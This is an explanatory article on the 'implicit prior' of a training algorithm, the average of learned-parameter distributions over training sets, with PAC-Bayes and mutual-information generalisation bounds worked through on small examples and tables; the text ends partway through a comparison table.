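# The implicit prior of a training algorithm: the average distribution of learned parameters over training sets

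## What is the implicit prior of a training algorithm?

In machine learning, the implicit prior of a training algorithm is the distribution of the parameters it produces, averaged over all the training sets the data source could produce. It describes which parameters to expect from the algorithm before we know the training set. David McAllester, a computer scientist at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, named it in *Implicit Regularization* (2022), a set of slides for his course *TTIC 31230*, Fundamentals of Deep Learning. The idea belongs to the theory of generalisation, which studies when a model that fits its training data will also do well on new data.

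### Population, loss and gradient descent

The theory starts with a population Pop, a probability distribution over examples. For a program that labels photographs, an example is a pair (x, y) of a picture and its correct label. A training set Train consists of N independent draws from the population, written Train ∼ Popᴺ. Strictly speaking, it is a sequence rather than a set, because the draws are ordered and can repeat.

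The model's parameters, written Φ, are a list of numbers that determine how it behaves. The image classifier used as the example in McAllester's *The Fundamental Equations of Deep Learning* (2020) has 138 million of them. A loss function L(Φ, x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters Φ does on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Deep networks more often train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and 4.61 when it is 0.01.

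The training loss is the average loss over the N training examples. The population loss is the expected loss on a new example from Pop. The population loss is what matters in use, but nobody has the whole population to compute it from. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. A classifier that mislabels 2% of its training pictures and 7% of new ones has a gap of 0.05. The gap tends to be positive because the algorithm fits Φ to those particular N examples. If Φ were chosen independently of them, the training loss would be an unbiased estimate of the population loss, so the gap would average zero.

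The standard way to choose Φ is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. It begins at a random starting point. At each step it takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient ĝ (the direction in which the average loss on the batch rises fastest) and moves a short distance the other way:

Φ ← Φ − η ĝ

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the step. The batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole population. McAllester's *Stochastic Gradient Descent (SGD)* (2020) illustrates this noise with a single parameter β and the loss ½(β − y)², for which the best β is the population mean of y. The batch gradient is β minus the batch mean of y. The mean of a finite batch rarely equals the population mean exactly, so a step usually moves β even when it is already optimal, and a different batch would have moved it to a different value.

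### From one training set to a density

SGD therefore has no single output for a given training set. Batch order is one source of variation, and *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) lists others: the random starting weights, random alterations of the training data, layers that behave randomly during training, and the hardware. Hardware alone can have a noticeable effect. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, describes 24 retrainings of one model with the same starting weights, data order and training noise. Only the order in which several processors added up rounded numbers could vary. The final weights still differed by about 5–6% of their norm (their length as a vector), with one run 33% away.

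Such runs can have different parameters and still perform almost equally well. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), language models with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens (word fragments), had a standard deviation in loss of only about 0.008 when both the starting weights and the data order varied. But the implicit prior is a distribution over parameters, so it includes differences between runs that don't show up in their losses.

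The output of a training algorithm is naturally described by a probability distribution over Φ, one for each training set. McAllester writes this distribution as p(Φ|Train) and defines a training algorithm as any map from a training set to such a density, which assigns probability per unit of volume in parameter space. His example is SGD with a little random noise added to the final parameters, which makes the density smooth and so keeps the information measures below from becoming infinite. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) set up learning the same way in *Generalization Bounds* and point out that the map is defined for one training set size at a time. The definition therefore doesn't require an algorithm to behave similarly on a thousand examples and on a million.

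We can't observe all of p(Φ|Train), and an ordinary training run gives only one draw from it. Projects that deliberately repeat a run come closest to sampling it. For example, *PolyPythias* (2025) extended a family of language models to ten runs at each of five sizes. Ten runs give some information about the spread of p(Φ|Train) for one body of text. They don't show what the same algorithm would have learned from a different body of text from the same source, and the implicit prior includes that variation too.

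### The average over training sets

Imagine drawing a training set from the population, running the algorithm on it, and writing down both the training set and the parameters that come out. Repeating this with a fresh training set each time produces pairs (Train, Φ) that follow a joint distribution: the probability of drawing Train times the density p(Φ|Train). Now cross out the first entry of every pair. The parameters that remain follow the marginal distribution of Φ, and this is the implicit prior:

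p(Φ) = E[ p(Φ|Train) ], with Train ∼ Popᴺ

The symbol E stands for the expectation, here an average over training sets weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose the population contains three equally likely examples and the training set is a single example, so N = 1. The model has only two possible parameter settings, A and B, so the densities reduce to ordinary probabilities. The algorithm returns A with probability 0.9 if it receives example 1, 0.8 if it receives example 2, and 0.1 if it receives example 3. Each entry in the last two columns is the probability of drawing that example, 1/3, times the probability that the algorithm returns that setting given the example.

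| Training set | Probability of A given Train | Probability of B given Train | Joint probability with A | Joint probability with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.033 |
| Example 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
| Example 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.300 |
| Sum | | | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The implicit prior is the average of each column. It gives A probability (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 = 0.6 and B probability 0.4. None of the three training sets leads to exactly these probabilities, and the definition doesn't require one to.

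The value 0.6 depends on the algorithm, the population and N. If example 1 made up half of the population and the other two a quarter each, the same algorithm would have an implicit prior of 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.675 for A. Now suppose that N is 2 and the population is the original one. The algorithm draws a provisional setting from each example with the probabilities in the table, and returns A only if both draws are A. Because the two examples are independent, the implicit prior of A falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. So a phrase like "the implicit prior of SGD" is incomplete. The same code has one implicit prior on ten thousand photographs, another on a million, and another on chess games. Changing the network, the learning rate or the stopping time also changes the implicit prior, because these are all part of the algorithm.

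The implicit prior does not depend on which training set was drawn. If the draw is example 3, the output density gives A a probability of only 0.1, while the implicit prior still gives A 0.6. The implicit prior describes parameters after training, so it also differs from the distribution of the random starting weights, which is usually a simple bell curve that a programmer chose.

McAllester had defined this distribution nine years before it was called the implicit prior, in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013), where he called it the "expected posterior". *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) calls it the "oracle prior", because only someone who knew the population could write it down, and traces its use back to Langford and Blum (2003).

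### How far one run lies from the average

Comparing the output density with the implicit prior requires a measure of how much two distributions differ. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For densities q and p it is the expected logarithm of their ratio, with Φ drawn from the first:

KL(q, p) = E[ ln( q(Φ)/p(Φ) ) ], with Φ ∼ q

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For a run on example 3, the divergence from the output density to the implicit prior is

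0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) = −0.179 + 0.730 = 0.551 nats.

The first term is negative because that run makes A less likely than the average run does, but the total is never negative. McAllester's *Some Information Theory* (2023) derives this from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of convex functions. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Unlike an everyday distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions. Measured from the implicit prior to example 3's output density instead, it is 0.751 nats.

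The corresponding figures for examples 1 and 2 are 0.226 and 0.092 nats. Example 2 moves the odds least, from 0.6 to 0.8, and has the smallest divergence. The average over training sets is the mutual information between the parameters and the training set:

I(Φ;Train) = (0.226 + 0.092 + 0.551)/3 = 0.29 nats.

Mutual information measures how much information the learned parameters contain, on average, about the training set that produced them. If an algorithm ignored its data, its output density would be the same for every training set and equal to the implicit prior, so the mutual information would be zero. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, read a low value as a sign that the algorithm's output is stable across training sets, and hence that it should generalise better. But an algorithm that ignores its data has no generalisation gap on average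 even though it has learned nothing, so a useful guarantee must also include the training loss.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds count both. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) They put an upper limit on the population loss, made of the training loss and the KL divergence from the output density to some prior, and the limit holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. The form in McAllester's slides is

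L ≤ (10/9) ( L̂ + (5 Lmax/N) ( KL + ln(1/δ) ) )

Here L is the population loss and L̂ the training loss, both averaged over Φ drawn from the output density, so the guarantee is about a randomly drawn model rather than any particular one. Lmax is the largest possible loss. Cross-entropy loss is unbounded, so one has to cap it to use the bound. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of failure the user will tolerate. KL stands for KL(p(Φ|Train), p(Φ)) when the prior is the implicit one. The constants 10/9 and 5 come from setting λ = 5 in a more general version in McAllester's *Generalization Theory*, which allows any λ > ½ chosen before the training set is drawn. McAllester considers the resulting leading factor of 10/9 close enough to 1.

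Suppose, for illustration, that there are N = 10,000 training examples, each mistake has a loss of 1, the training loss is 0.02, and δ = 0.05, so ln(1/δ) is about 3. If the KL divergence is 500 nats, the bound limits the population loss to about 0.30. That is far above 0.02, but it rules out a model that guesses between two equally common labels. At 2,000 nats the limit is about 1.13, which is vacuous because no loss exceeds 1. Even with a training loss of zero, the bound becomes vacuous once KL + ln(1/δ) reaches 0.18 nats per training example. Staying below that limit is hard for a network with millions of parameters, and whether a proof can do so depends largely on the choice of prior.

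The 2022 slide has two errors in its version of the bound. It closes a bracket too early, which leaves ln(1/δ) outside the factor 5Lmax/N; the 2013 tutorial places the term correctly. It also replaces the KL divergence with I(Φ;Train), which is the average of that divergence over training sets. In the three-example population, the bound for a run on example 3 must use that run's own divergence of 0.551 nats, because the average of 0.29 would understate it.

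The bound is valid for any prior that does not depend on the training examples used to compute L̂. Many analyses use a bell curve centred on zero, which meets this condition and makes the algebra easy. The implicit prior also meets it, because it depends on Pop and N but not on the draw of Train. McAllester singles out the implicit prior because it is optimal for the given algorithm among all the priors the theorem allows.

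## In what sense is it a prior?

To most statisticians, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. The implicit prior doesn't fit this definition well, because anyone who knew the population well enough to write it down would have little left to learn. Machine learning uses the word more loosely. In an undated blog post, *Prior, “Prior” and Bias*, John Langford, co-author of the 2003 paper behind the oracle prior, distinguished three ways of preferring some predictors to others: a Bayesian's prior, the "prior" in a prediction bound, and the bias of an algorithm.

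### Belief, reference distribution and bias

Langford describes a Bayesian prior as a probability distribution over the distributions that might be generating the data. Someone with an unfamiliar coin, for example, might consider every chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. After some flips, she uses Bayes' rule to get her posterior: she multiplies the prior density of each value by the probability of those flips under that value, then rescales the result so that it integrates to 1. A Bayesian who replied to the post objected to the idea of a distribution that generates the data. That reader held that there are only the data and one's coherent beliefs, and that a Bayesian prior differs only slightly from the prior in a bound.

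For PAC-Bayes bounds the difference is larger than that, because the theorem requires no belief at all. Langford describes this kind of prior as the degree to which one hopes each classifier will predict well, but the theorem doesn't require that hope either. Van Erven writes in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) that the prior "need not have anything to do with prior beliefs". The one real condition is that the prior must be the same for every training set, and his proof shows why. For a single fixed Φ, the training examples are independent draws, which limits how far the training loss is likely to fall below the population loss. The proof averages this fact over Φ drawn from the prior, then swaps the order of the averages over Φ and over training sets. This swap is valid only if the prior doesn't depend on the training set.

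A badly chosen prior makes the KL divergence large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, lists "No belief in prior correctness" among the differences between PAC-Bayes and Bayesian learning. The output density, which PAC-Bayes papers call the posterior, doesn't have to come from the prior by Bayes' rule. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, stress that it can be any distribution over the parameters.

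The implicit prior meets the PAC-Bayes condition exactly. It depends on the population, but *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) describes such "distribution-dependent priors" as heavily used. Lotfi and colleagues calculate that picking the best of k priors after looking at the training set loosens the bound as much as adding ln k to the KL divergence, or 6.9 nats for a thousand priors. Tuning a prior's settings continuously on the training set means searching infinitely many priors, and the guarantee no longer holds.

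Even when the same distribution serves as both kinds of prior, it has a different weight in each. McAllester compares two people choosing a single predictor h from a list, with prior probabilities P(h) and cross-entropy loss. The Bayesian who wants the most probable predictor minimises

L̂(h) + (1/N)(−ln P(h)),

while the person who wants the best guarantee minimises

L̂(h) + (5Lmax/N)(−ln P(h)).

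If the largest possible loss is 4 nats, the prior counts twenty times as heavily in the guarantee as in the Bayesian calculation. The guarantee has to allow for an unlucky training set, while the Bayesian calculation assumes the prior is correct.

The bias of an algorithm is a looser notion. Langford's examples are penalty terms and stopping a neural network's training early, both of which favour some predictors without an explicit distribution. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Inductive Bias* cites a stricter definition from Tom Mitchell's textbook, in which the inductive bias is the assumptions that, together with the data, logically imply the algorithm's outputs.

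Every algorithm that learns needs some bias. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown function f that maps the integers from 0 to 18 to integers in the same range, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that agree with these three observations, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. A Bayesian whose prior is uniform over all functions therefore learns nothing about f(0). Guessing that f(x) = x requires a preference that didn't come from the data. A Bayesian states such a preference as a prior, whereas other methods introduce it through the hypotheses they try.

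The implicit prior depends on both the algorithm's bias and the population, so it does not describe the bias alone. It changes with the population even when the bias stays the same, and two algorithms with different biases can have the same implicit prior. In the earlier population of three examples, the algorithm returned A with an average probability of 0.6. An algorithm that ignored its data and returned A with probability 0.6 every time would have the same implicit prior. But after example 3, the first algorithm returns A with probability 0.1, while the second still returns it with probability 0.6.

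### When the average posterior is the prior

Bayesian inference is a training algorithm in McAllester's sense, because it turns a training set into a density over parameters. It therefore has an implicit prior, and we can ask whether this is the prior the Bayesian started with.

Write π(Φ) for her prior and p(Train|Φ) for the probability of a training set under parameters Φ. Before any data arrive, she can already predict how likely each training set is, by averaging over her prior:

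m(Train) = ∫ p(Train|Φ) π(Φ) dΦ

This is her predictive distribution. By Bayes' rule, her posterior is π(Φ) p(Train|Φ) / m(Train). Now average the posterior over training sets drawn from m. The weight m(Train) cancels the denominator, which leaves

∫ π(Φ) p(Train|Φ) dTrain = π(Φ),

because the probabilities of all training sets under a fixed Φ add up to 1. So her average posterior is her prior. She may expect to change her mind, but she can't expect to change it in a particular direction, or she would have changed it already.

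Statisticians use this rule to check inference software for errors. They repeatedly draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, and run the inference program, then compare the average posterior with the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák et al., 2022) traces the idea to Geweke (2004). *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) points out that a program that ignores the data and always returns the prior also passes this check.

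The implicit prior averages over training sets from the actual population instead. The weight is then the probability of Train under Popᴺ, which no longer cancels m(Train), and the average becomes

p(Φ) = π(Φ) × E[ p(Train|Φ) / m(Train) ], with Train ∼ Popᴺ.

The expectation is above 1 for parameters that tend to give the population's training sets more probability than the Bayesian did, so her implicit prior is her own prior with extra weight on those parameters.

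### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Suppose the parameter Φ is a coin's chance of heads, the Bayesian's prior is uniform between 0 and 1, and the training set is ten flips. If k of them are heads, her posterior has density

11 × C(10,k) × Φᵏ(1 − Φ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10,k) is the number of ways to place k heads among ten flips. The mean of this posterior is (k + 1)/12.

Her own predictions give each of the eleven possible values of k the same probability, 1/11. Averaging the posteriors with those weights cancels the factor of 11 and leaves the sum of C(10,k) Φᵏ(1 − Φ)¹⁰⁻ᵏ over all k. That sum is 1 for every Φ, because it adds the probabilities of every possible number of heads. The average is therefore the uniform density again, as the rule requires.

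If the real coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, seven heads has probability 0.27 rather than 0.09, and no heads has a probability of about 6 in a million. The expected number of heads is 7, so the averaged posterior has mean 8/12, or 0.667. Its variance is the sum of the variance of the posterior mean across training sets, 0.0146, and the average variance within each posterior, 0.0160. The total is 0.0306, which gives a standard deviation of 0.175. The same calculation for other numbers of flips gives the following.

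| Flips in the training set | Mean of the implicit prior | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.175 |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.020 |

The implicit prior is her uniform prior when there are no flips. With a thousand flips, it is a narrow peak at the true value, even though she began each run believing that all values were equally likely.

The implicit prior is a forecast of the algorithm's output, not a belief about which parameters are right. In the row for ten flips, someone who knew the coin's bias would put all her probability on 0.7. The distribution with mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.175 is what she would forecast, before the flips, for a random draw from the learner's posterior.

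The Bayesian gets her own prior back from the real population if her predictions for the training set match Popᴺ. For a single flip, her prior only needs a mean of 0.7, however wide it is. For two flips, she would also have to give two heads a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. Her actual probability for two heads is the average of Φ² under her prior, which, with a mean of 0.7, is more than 0.49 unless she is certain that Φ = 0.7. So no prior spread over a range of values comes back unchanged from two or more flips of one coin. To recover the uniform prior from ten flips, we would have to take a new coin for each training set, with its chance of heads drawn uniformly. McAllester's definition has only one population, which corresponds to one coin.

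Van Erven raised this question for a slightly wider class of posteriors. He asked whether any prior equals its own average posterior over the real population and, if so, whether there is only one. Any prior that puts all its probability on one hypothesis has this property, because no data can change it. There are therefore at least as many such priors as hypotheses, though these single-hypothesis priors are useless for learning.

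*Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that isolates the effect of the averaging distribution by making the inference exact. The prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data are one measurement with noise of standard deviation 1. If the measurement is 2, the posterior has mean 1. Cai and colleagues then draw new parameters from this posterior instead of the prior, simulate a measurement from each, and compute the exact posterior for each measurement. The new measurements centre on 1, but the new posteriors centre on 0.5, halfway back to the prior's mean. The coin's implicit prior is also pulled toward the original prior, but less strongly, with a mean of 0.667 that lies between the original prior's 0.5 and the true 0.7.

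### Averaging posteriors on purpose

Some Bayesian statisticians build priors by this kind of averaging. Pérez and Berger (2002), in *Expected-posterior prior distributions for model selection*, wanted to compare models whose default priors are improper, meaning that they don't integrate to a finite number. A flat density over all real numbers is an example. One can multiply an improper prior by any constant, and a Bayesian comparison of two models depends on the ratio of those constants, so the result is arbitrary. Their remedy is to imagine a small training sample y*, update each model's default prior on it, and average the posteriors over a distribution m* of imaginary samples:

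π*(Φ) = ∫ π(Φ|y*) m*(y*) dy*

This is the same operation that defines the implicit prior, with m* in place of Popᴺ. The sample is usually the smallest that makes every posterior proper, which limits the information in the new prior.

The statistician chooses m*. *Lecture 6* (Berger, 2012) lists three options: an expert can supply a distribution for future data, a model that is a special case of all the others can supply its predictions, or the observed data can be resampled. *Power-Expected-Posterior Priors for Variable Selection in Gaussian Linear Models* (Fouskakis, Ntzoufras and Draper, 2013) notes that under the second option, the simplest model's expected-posterior prior is its default prior. This is because averaging a model's posterior over its own predictions returns its prior. The more complex models get priors that lean towards the simple one.

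Berger's lecture applies this to the search for the Higgs boson, where events arrive at a known background rate b plus an unknown signal rate s. The default prior 1/(s + b) is improper. After one imaginary waiting time x between events, it becomes the proper posterior x e^(−sx). The simplest model, with no signal, predicts waiting times with density b e^(−bx). Averaging the posterior over those times gives

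π*(s) = b/(s + b)².

This density integrates to 1, and half of its probability is on signals weaker than the background. The original prior had no usable scale, so the scale of this density comes from data that nobody observed.

For the implicit prior, by contrast, the population determines m*, and the samples have the full size N. The difference in size matters. Fouskakis and colleagues warn that expected-posterior priors can be far more informative than intended when the data points barely outnumber the explanatory variables. They correct for this by raising the likelihood of the imaginary sample to a small power, so that the whole sample counts as one data point. The implicit prior has no such correction, so for the coin it narrows as N grows.

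Resampling the observed data comes closest to using the real population. Berger and Pericchi (2004), in *Training Samples in Objective Bayesian Model Selection*, define this version of the prior as the average posterior over all the smallest usable subsets of the data. But this prior depends on the training set, so it can't be used in a PAC-Bayes bound computed on the same examples.

### Starting weights and penalty terms

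The implicit prior is easy to confuse with the initialisation distribution, from which the program draws the starting weights. The two are the same if training stops after zero steps, because the algorithm then returns its starting weights whatever the data. From the first step onwards they generally differ. Research on the functions that randomly initialised networks compute is therefore about the starting point, and applying it to trained networks requires a further argument.

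The one-parameter model from McAllester's lectures, with loss ½(β − y)², shows how the implicit prior can differ from the distribution of starting values. Here y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails on the same coin, so the best β is 0.7. The starting β is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and SGD runs with a learning rate of 0.1, using one new flip at each step. Each step replaces β with 0.9β + 0.1y. After ten steps, 35% of the starting value remains, and the implicit prior has mean 0.456 and standard deviation 0.362. After fifty steps, only 0.5% remains, the mean is 0.696, and the standard deviation is 0.105. More flips hardly reduce the spread after that, because at a fixed learning rate the latest few flips keep moving β. The spread of the Bayesian's implicit prior on the same coin, by contrast, keeps shrinking toward zero as the number of flips grows.

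The other distribution comes from the L2 penalty, a common addition to the training loss that is proportional to ‖Φ‖², the sum of the squared parameters. It has a Bayesian reading, which McAllester derives. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation σ for each parameter. Finding the most probable Φ after training then means minimising the sum of the cross-entropy losses plus ‖Φ‖²/(2σ²), since the second term is −ln p(Φ) up to a constant. Dividing by N turns the sum into the training loss:

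L̂(Φ) + ‖Φ‖²/(2Nσ²)

With N = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.005 ‖Φ‖².

The Gaussian in this derivation is a fixed prior, which a programmer can choose before seeing any data. It is one part of the algorithm, whereas the implicit prior describes the parameters the algorithm learns. An algorithm can also be biased toward small parameters without a penalty in its loss, as SGD is in some linear regressions.

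The coin example shows how much the two distributions can differ. With σ = 1 and ten flips, the penalty is 0.05β², and the β that minimises the penalised loss is the fraction of heads divided by 1.1. Over all possible training sets, this β has mean 0.636 and standard deviation 0.132, while the Gaussian behind the penalty has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a thousand flips, the penalty falls to 0.0005β² and the solutions have mean 0.699 and standard deviation 0.014, but the Gaussian stays the same.

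## How is the learned solution related to the implicit prior?

The implicit prior is an average over training sets, so it does not record which training set produced which parameters. Three exact equations relate it to the parameters learned from one particular training set. They hold for every training algorithm, and we can check them on the earlier population of three equally likely examples. There the training set is a single example, and the algorithm returns A with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1, depending on which example it receives.

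### Any algorithm as a Bayesian update

There are two ways to generate a pair (Train, Φ) with the right joint distribution. One is to draw a training set from the population and then run the algorithm. The other is to draw Φ from the implicit prior and then draw a training set from p(Train|Φ), the distribution of training sets among the runs that end at those parameters. Both give the same joint density:

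Popᴺ(Train) p(Φ|Train) = p(Φ) p(Train|Φ)

Dividing by Popᴺ(Train), the probability of drawing that training set, gives

p(Φ|Train) = p(Φ) × p(Train|Φ) / Popᴺ(Train).

This is Bayes' rule, with the implicit prior as the prior and the output density as the posterior. *Corrections to "The Method of Gaps"* (Perlaza, 2026) uses the same identity to analyse arbitrary randomised algorithms.

In the three-example population, p(Train|A) is the joint probability of each example with A, divided by the sum of these joint probabilities, 0.6. The results for the three examples are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.056. For B they are 0.083, 0.167 and 0.75. After example 3, the update gives A a probability of 0.6 × 0.0556/0.3333 = 0.1, which matches how often the algorithm returns A on that example.

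*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) calls p(Train|Φ) the backward channel because it runs from the parameters to the data. Someone who knows only that a run returned A can be fairly confident that the run did not train on example 3. The same quantities appear in research on privacy because learned parameters can reveal information about the training data in this way.

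The backward channel is generally not the likelihood that a Bayesian would use. In ordinary Bayesian learning, as Simeone and Romano describe it, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the training examples. Suppose that A has a cross-entropy loss of 0.25 on example 3 and B has a loss of 0.2. A then gives the correct label a probability of 0.78 and B gives it 0.82, so the model's likelihood favours B by a factor of only 1.05. A Bayesian who began with a probability of 0.6 on A would still have 0.59 on it afterwards. The backward channel favours B by a factor of 13.5, so the algorithm returns A only a tenth of the time in this case.

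The backward channel need not be a product over examples either. The two-example version of the algorithm, for instance, returns A only if it draws A from both examples. Among the runs that return B, each position holds example 1 with probability 0.24. If the positions were independent, both would hold example 1 with probability 0.057, but the actual probability is 0.033. Conditioning on the result makes the examples dependent, even though they are drawn independently from the population. Different positions in the training set can also have different distributions given the learned parameters. Perlaza's paper corrects an earlier lemma which implied that these distributions are always the same. Its counterexample is an algorithm whose output records which of two positions held a particular example.

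Every algorithm satisfies this identity, because p(Train|Φ) comes from the algorithm's own behaviour, so satisfying it doesn't make an algorithm rational. A Bayesian, by contrast, commits to a likelihood before seeing the data, and so can fail to update correctly. Consider a version of the algorithm that swaps the outputs A and B. After example 1 it usually returns B, although B has a loss of 0.5 there and A has none. Its output distribution is still an exact Bayesian update from its own implicit prior, which gives A a probability of 0.4. The update describes how an observer who knows the population and the algorithm would predict the output after learning the training set. These predictions can be entirely correct even when the parameters are bad.

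### The same expected loss on new data

Write L(Φ) for the population loss of one parameter setting. It depends on Φ but not on the training set that led to it. We can therefore average over training sets first:

E[ ∫ L(Φ) p(Φ|Train) dΦ ] = ∫ L(Φ) E[p(Φ|Train)] dΦ = ∫ L(Φ) p(Φ) dΦ

The trained model's expected population loss (left side) equals that of a random draw from the implicit prior (right side).

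In the example, A has a population loss of 0.1 and B has 0.4, so a draw from the implicit prior has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22. The trained model has an expected loss of 0.13 after example 1, 0.16 after example 2 and 0.37 after example 3, and these also average 0.22. The equality holds only on average. Training on example 3, for instance, gives a higher expected loss than a random draw from the implicit prior.

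Running the algorithm on a ghost sample, a second training set from the same population used only for analysis, produces such a draw. The equality means that a model trained on your data and a model trained on the ghost sample should do equally well on new examples, on average. Your model has an expected advantage only on your own training set. *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging* (Gomez-Uribe, 2022) shows that the equality holds even if the test examples come from a different distribution, as long as they are independent of the training set.

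Training still helps, because the implicit prior already contains its effects. Suppose the Bayesian who estimated the coin's chance of heads uses a random draw β from her posterior as her model, and its loss on a new flip y is ½(β − y)². Her expected population loss is 0.167 with no training flips, 0.121 with ten and 0.107 with a hundred, close to the minimum of 0.105. For each number of training flips, a draw from the implicit prior has exactly the same expected population loss as the model she trained. More data reduce this loss by moving the implicit prior towards better parameters.

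### An exact expression for the gap

Now compare the two models on the training set instead. Let Φ be the trained model and Φ′ a draw from the implicit prior that is independent of Train. The expected generalisation gap is

E[gap] = E[ L̂(Φ′, Train) ] − E[ L̂(Φ, Train) ],

where L̂(Φ, Train) is the training loss of Φ. To prove this, fix Φ′ and average its training loss over training sets. The result is L(Φ′), because each training example is a draw from the population. Averaging over Φ′ then gives the expected population loss of the implicit prior, which is also that of the trained model. Subtracting the trained model's training loss leaves the gap. This identity is the starting point for Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*.

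With an independent draw, the expected training loss in the example is 0.22. With the actual algorithm it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on example 1, and by the same calculation 0.14 on example 2 and 0.205 on example 3. These average about 0.132, so the gap is about 0.088.

Gomez-Uribe writes the same quantity as minus the integral over Φ of the covariance, across training sets, between the density p(Φ|Train) and the training loss of Φ. In the example, the covariance is −0.038 for A and −0.050 for B, so the gap is 0.088. The gap is positive because the algorithm returns A and B more often on the examples where each has a low loss.

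An algorithm can also have a higher loss on its training set than on the population. The perverse version has a training loss of 0.368 and a population loss of 0.28, so its gap is −0.088. Gomez-Uribe looked for a proof that the average gap is always positive but could not find one for algorithms in general, and this counterexample shows that no such proof exists.

In practice, the gap can be almost all of the population loss. Gomez-Uribe trained an image classifier with 2.8 million parameters many times, using a new random split of the same 60,000 images into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing for each seed. Over one range of learning rates and batch sizes, the training loss was about a hundredth of the test loss, so the gap was nearly equal to the test loss.

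### From the gap to mutual information

The gap depends on the difference between drawing Φ and Train jointly and drawing them independently. Mutual information measures how much those two distributions differ, so it can limit the gap. The derivation needs a general inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, for any two densities q and p and any function f:

E_q[f] ≤ KL(q, p) + ln E_p[eᶠ]

The inequality E_q[f] − KL(q, p) ≤ ln E_p[eᶠ] follows from Jensen's inequality, which gives E_q[ln(eᶠ p/q)] ≤ ln E_q[eᶠ p/q]. The left side of Jensen's inequality is E_q[f] − KL(q, p), and the right side is at most ln E_p[eᶠ].

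Let q be the joint distribution of Φ and Train, and let p be the distribution in which they are independent. The ratio q/p is then p(Φ|Train)/p(Φ), so KL(q, p) is the mutual information I(Φ;Train). For f take t × (L(Φ) − L̂(Φ, Train)), with t any positive number. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then for a fixed Φ the gap is an average of N independent terms with mean zero and a range of width 1. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, then limits the expectation of eᶠ to at most exp(t²/(8N)). This is true for every Φ, so it is also true for a random Φ independent of the training set. Dividing the inequality by t gives

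E[gap] ≤ I(Φ;Train)/t + t/(8N).

The right side is smallest at t = √(8N × I(Φ;Train)), which gives Xu and Raginsky's bound:

E[gap] ≤ √( I(Φ;Train) / (2N) )

Repeating the argument with a negative t shows that the same limit applies to the size of a negative gap.

This version of the proof follows Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, who apply the inequality to the gap. Xu and Raginsky apply it to the training loss itself, and their argument has a flaw. They infer that the training loss of a random, independent Φ varies little from its overall mean, because the training loss of each fixed Φ varies little from its own mean. But those means differ: in the example they are 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, and more training data would not bring them together. Subtracting the population loss first removes this variation, so the theorem still holds.

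Xu and Raginsky built on work by Russo and Zou, who had bounded the same kind of bias when an analyst chooses among finitely many options. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace related bounds in the PAC-Bayes literature back to at least 2006, but Xu and Raginsky's 2017 paper made the mutual information explicit and gave a short proof.

For 10,000 training examples, the bound keeps the expected gap to at most 0.05 if the parameters contain no more than 50 nats of information about the training set. The bound becomes vacuous at 2 nats per example. If there are k possible parameter settings, the information can't exceed ln k nats, but this limit is crude. For the image classifier with 138 million parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, ln k is about 3.1 billion, so this limit alone would give a useful guarantee only with more than 1.5 billion training examples.

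### Low information does not mean low loss

In the three-example population, the bound is √(0.29/2) = 0.38, while the actual gap is 0.088. The table compares this algorithm with several others on the same population.

| Algorithm | Mutual information (nats) | Training loss | Population loss | Gap | Bound on size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns A | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always returns B | 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
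| Original algorithm | 0.29 | 0.132 | 0.220 | 0.088 | 0.38 |
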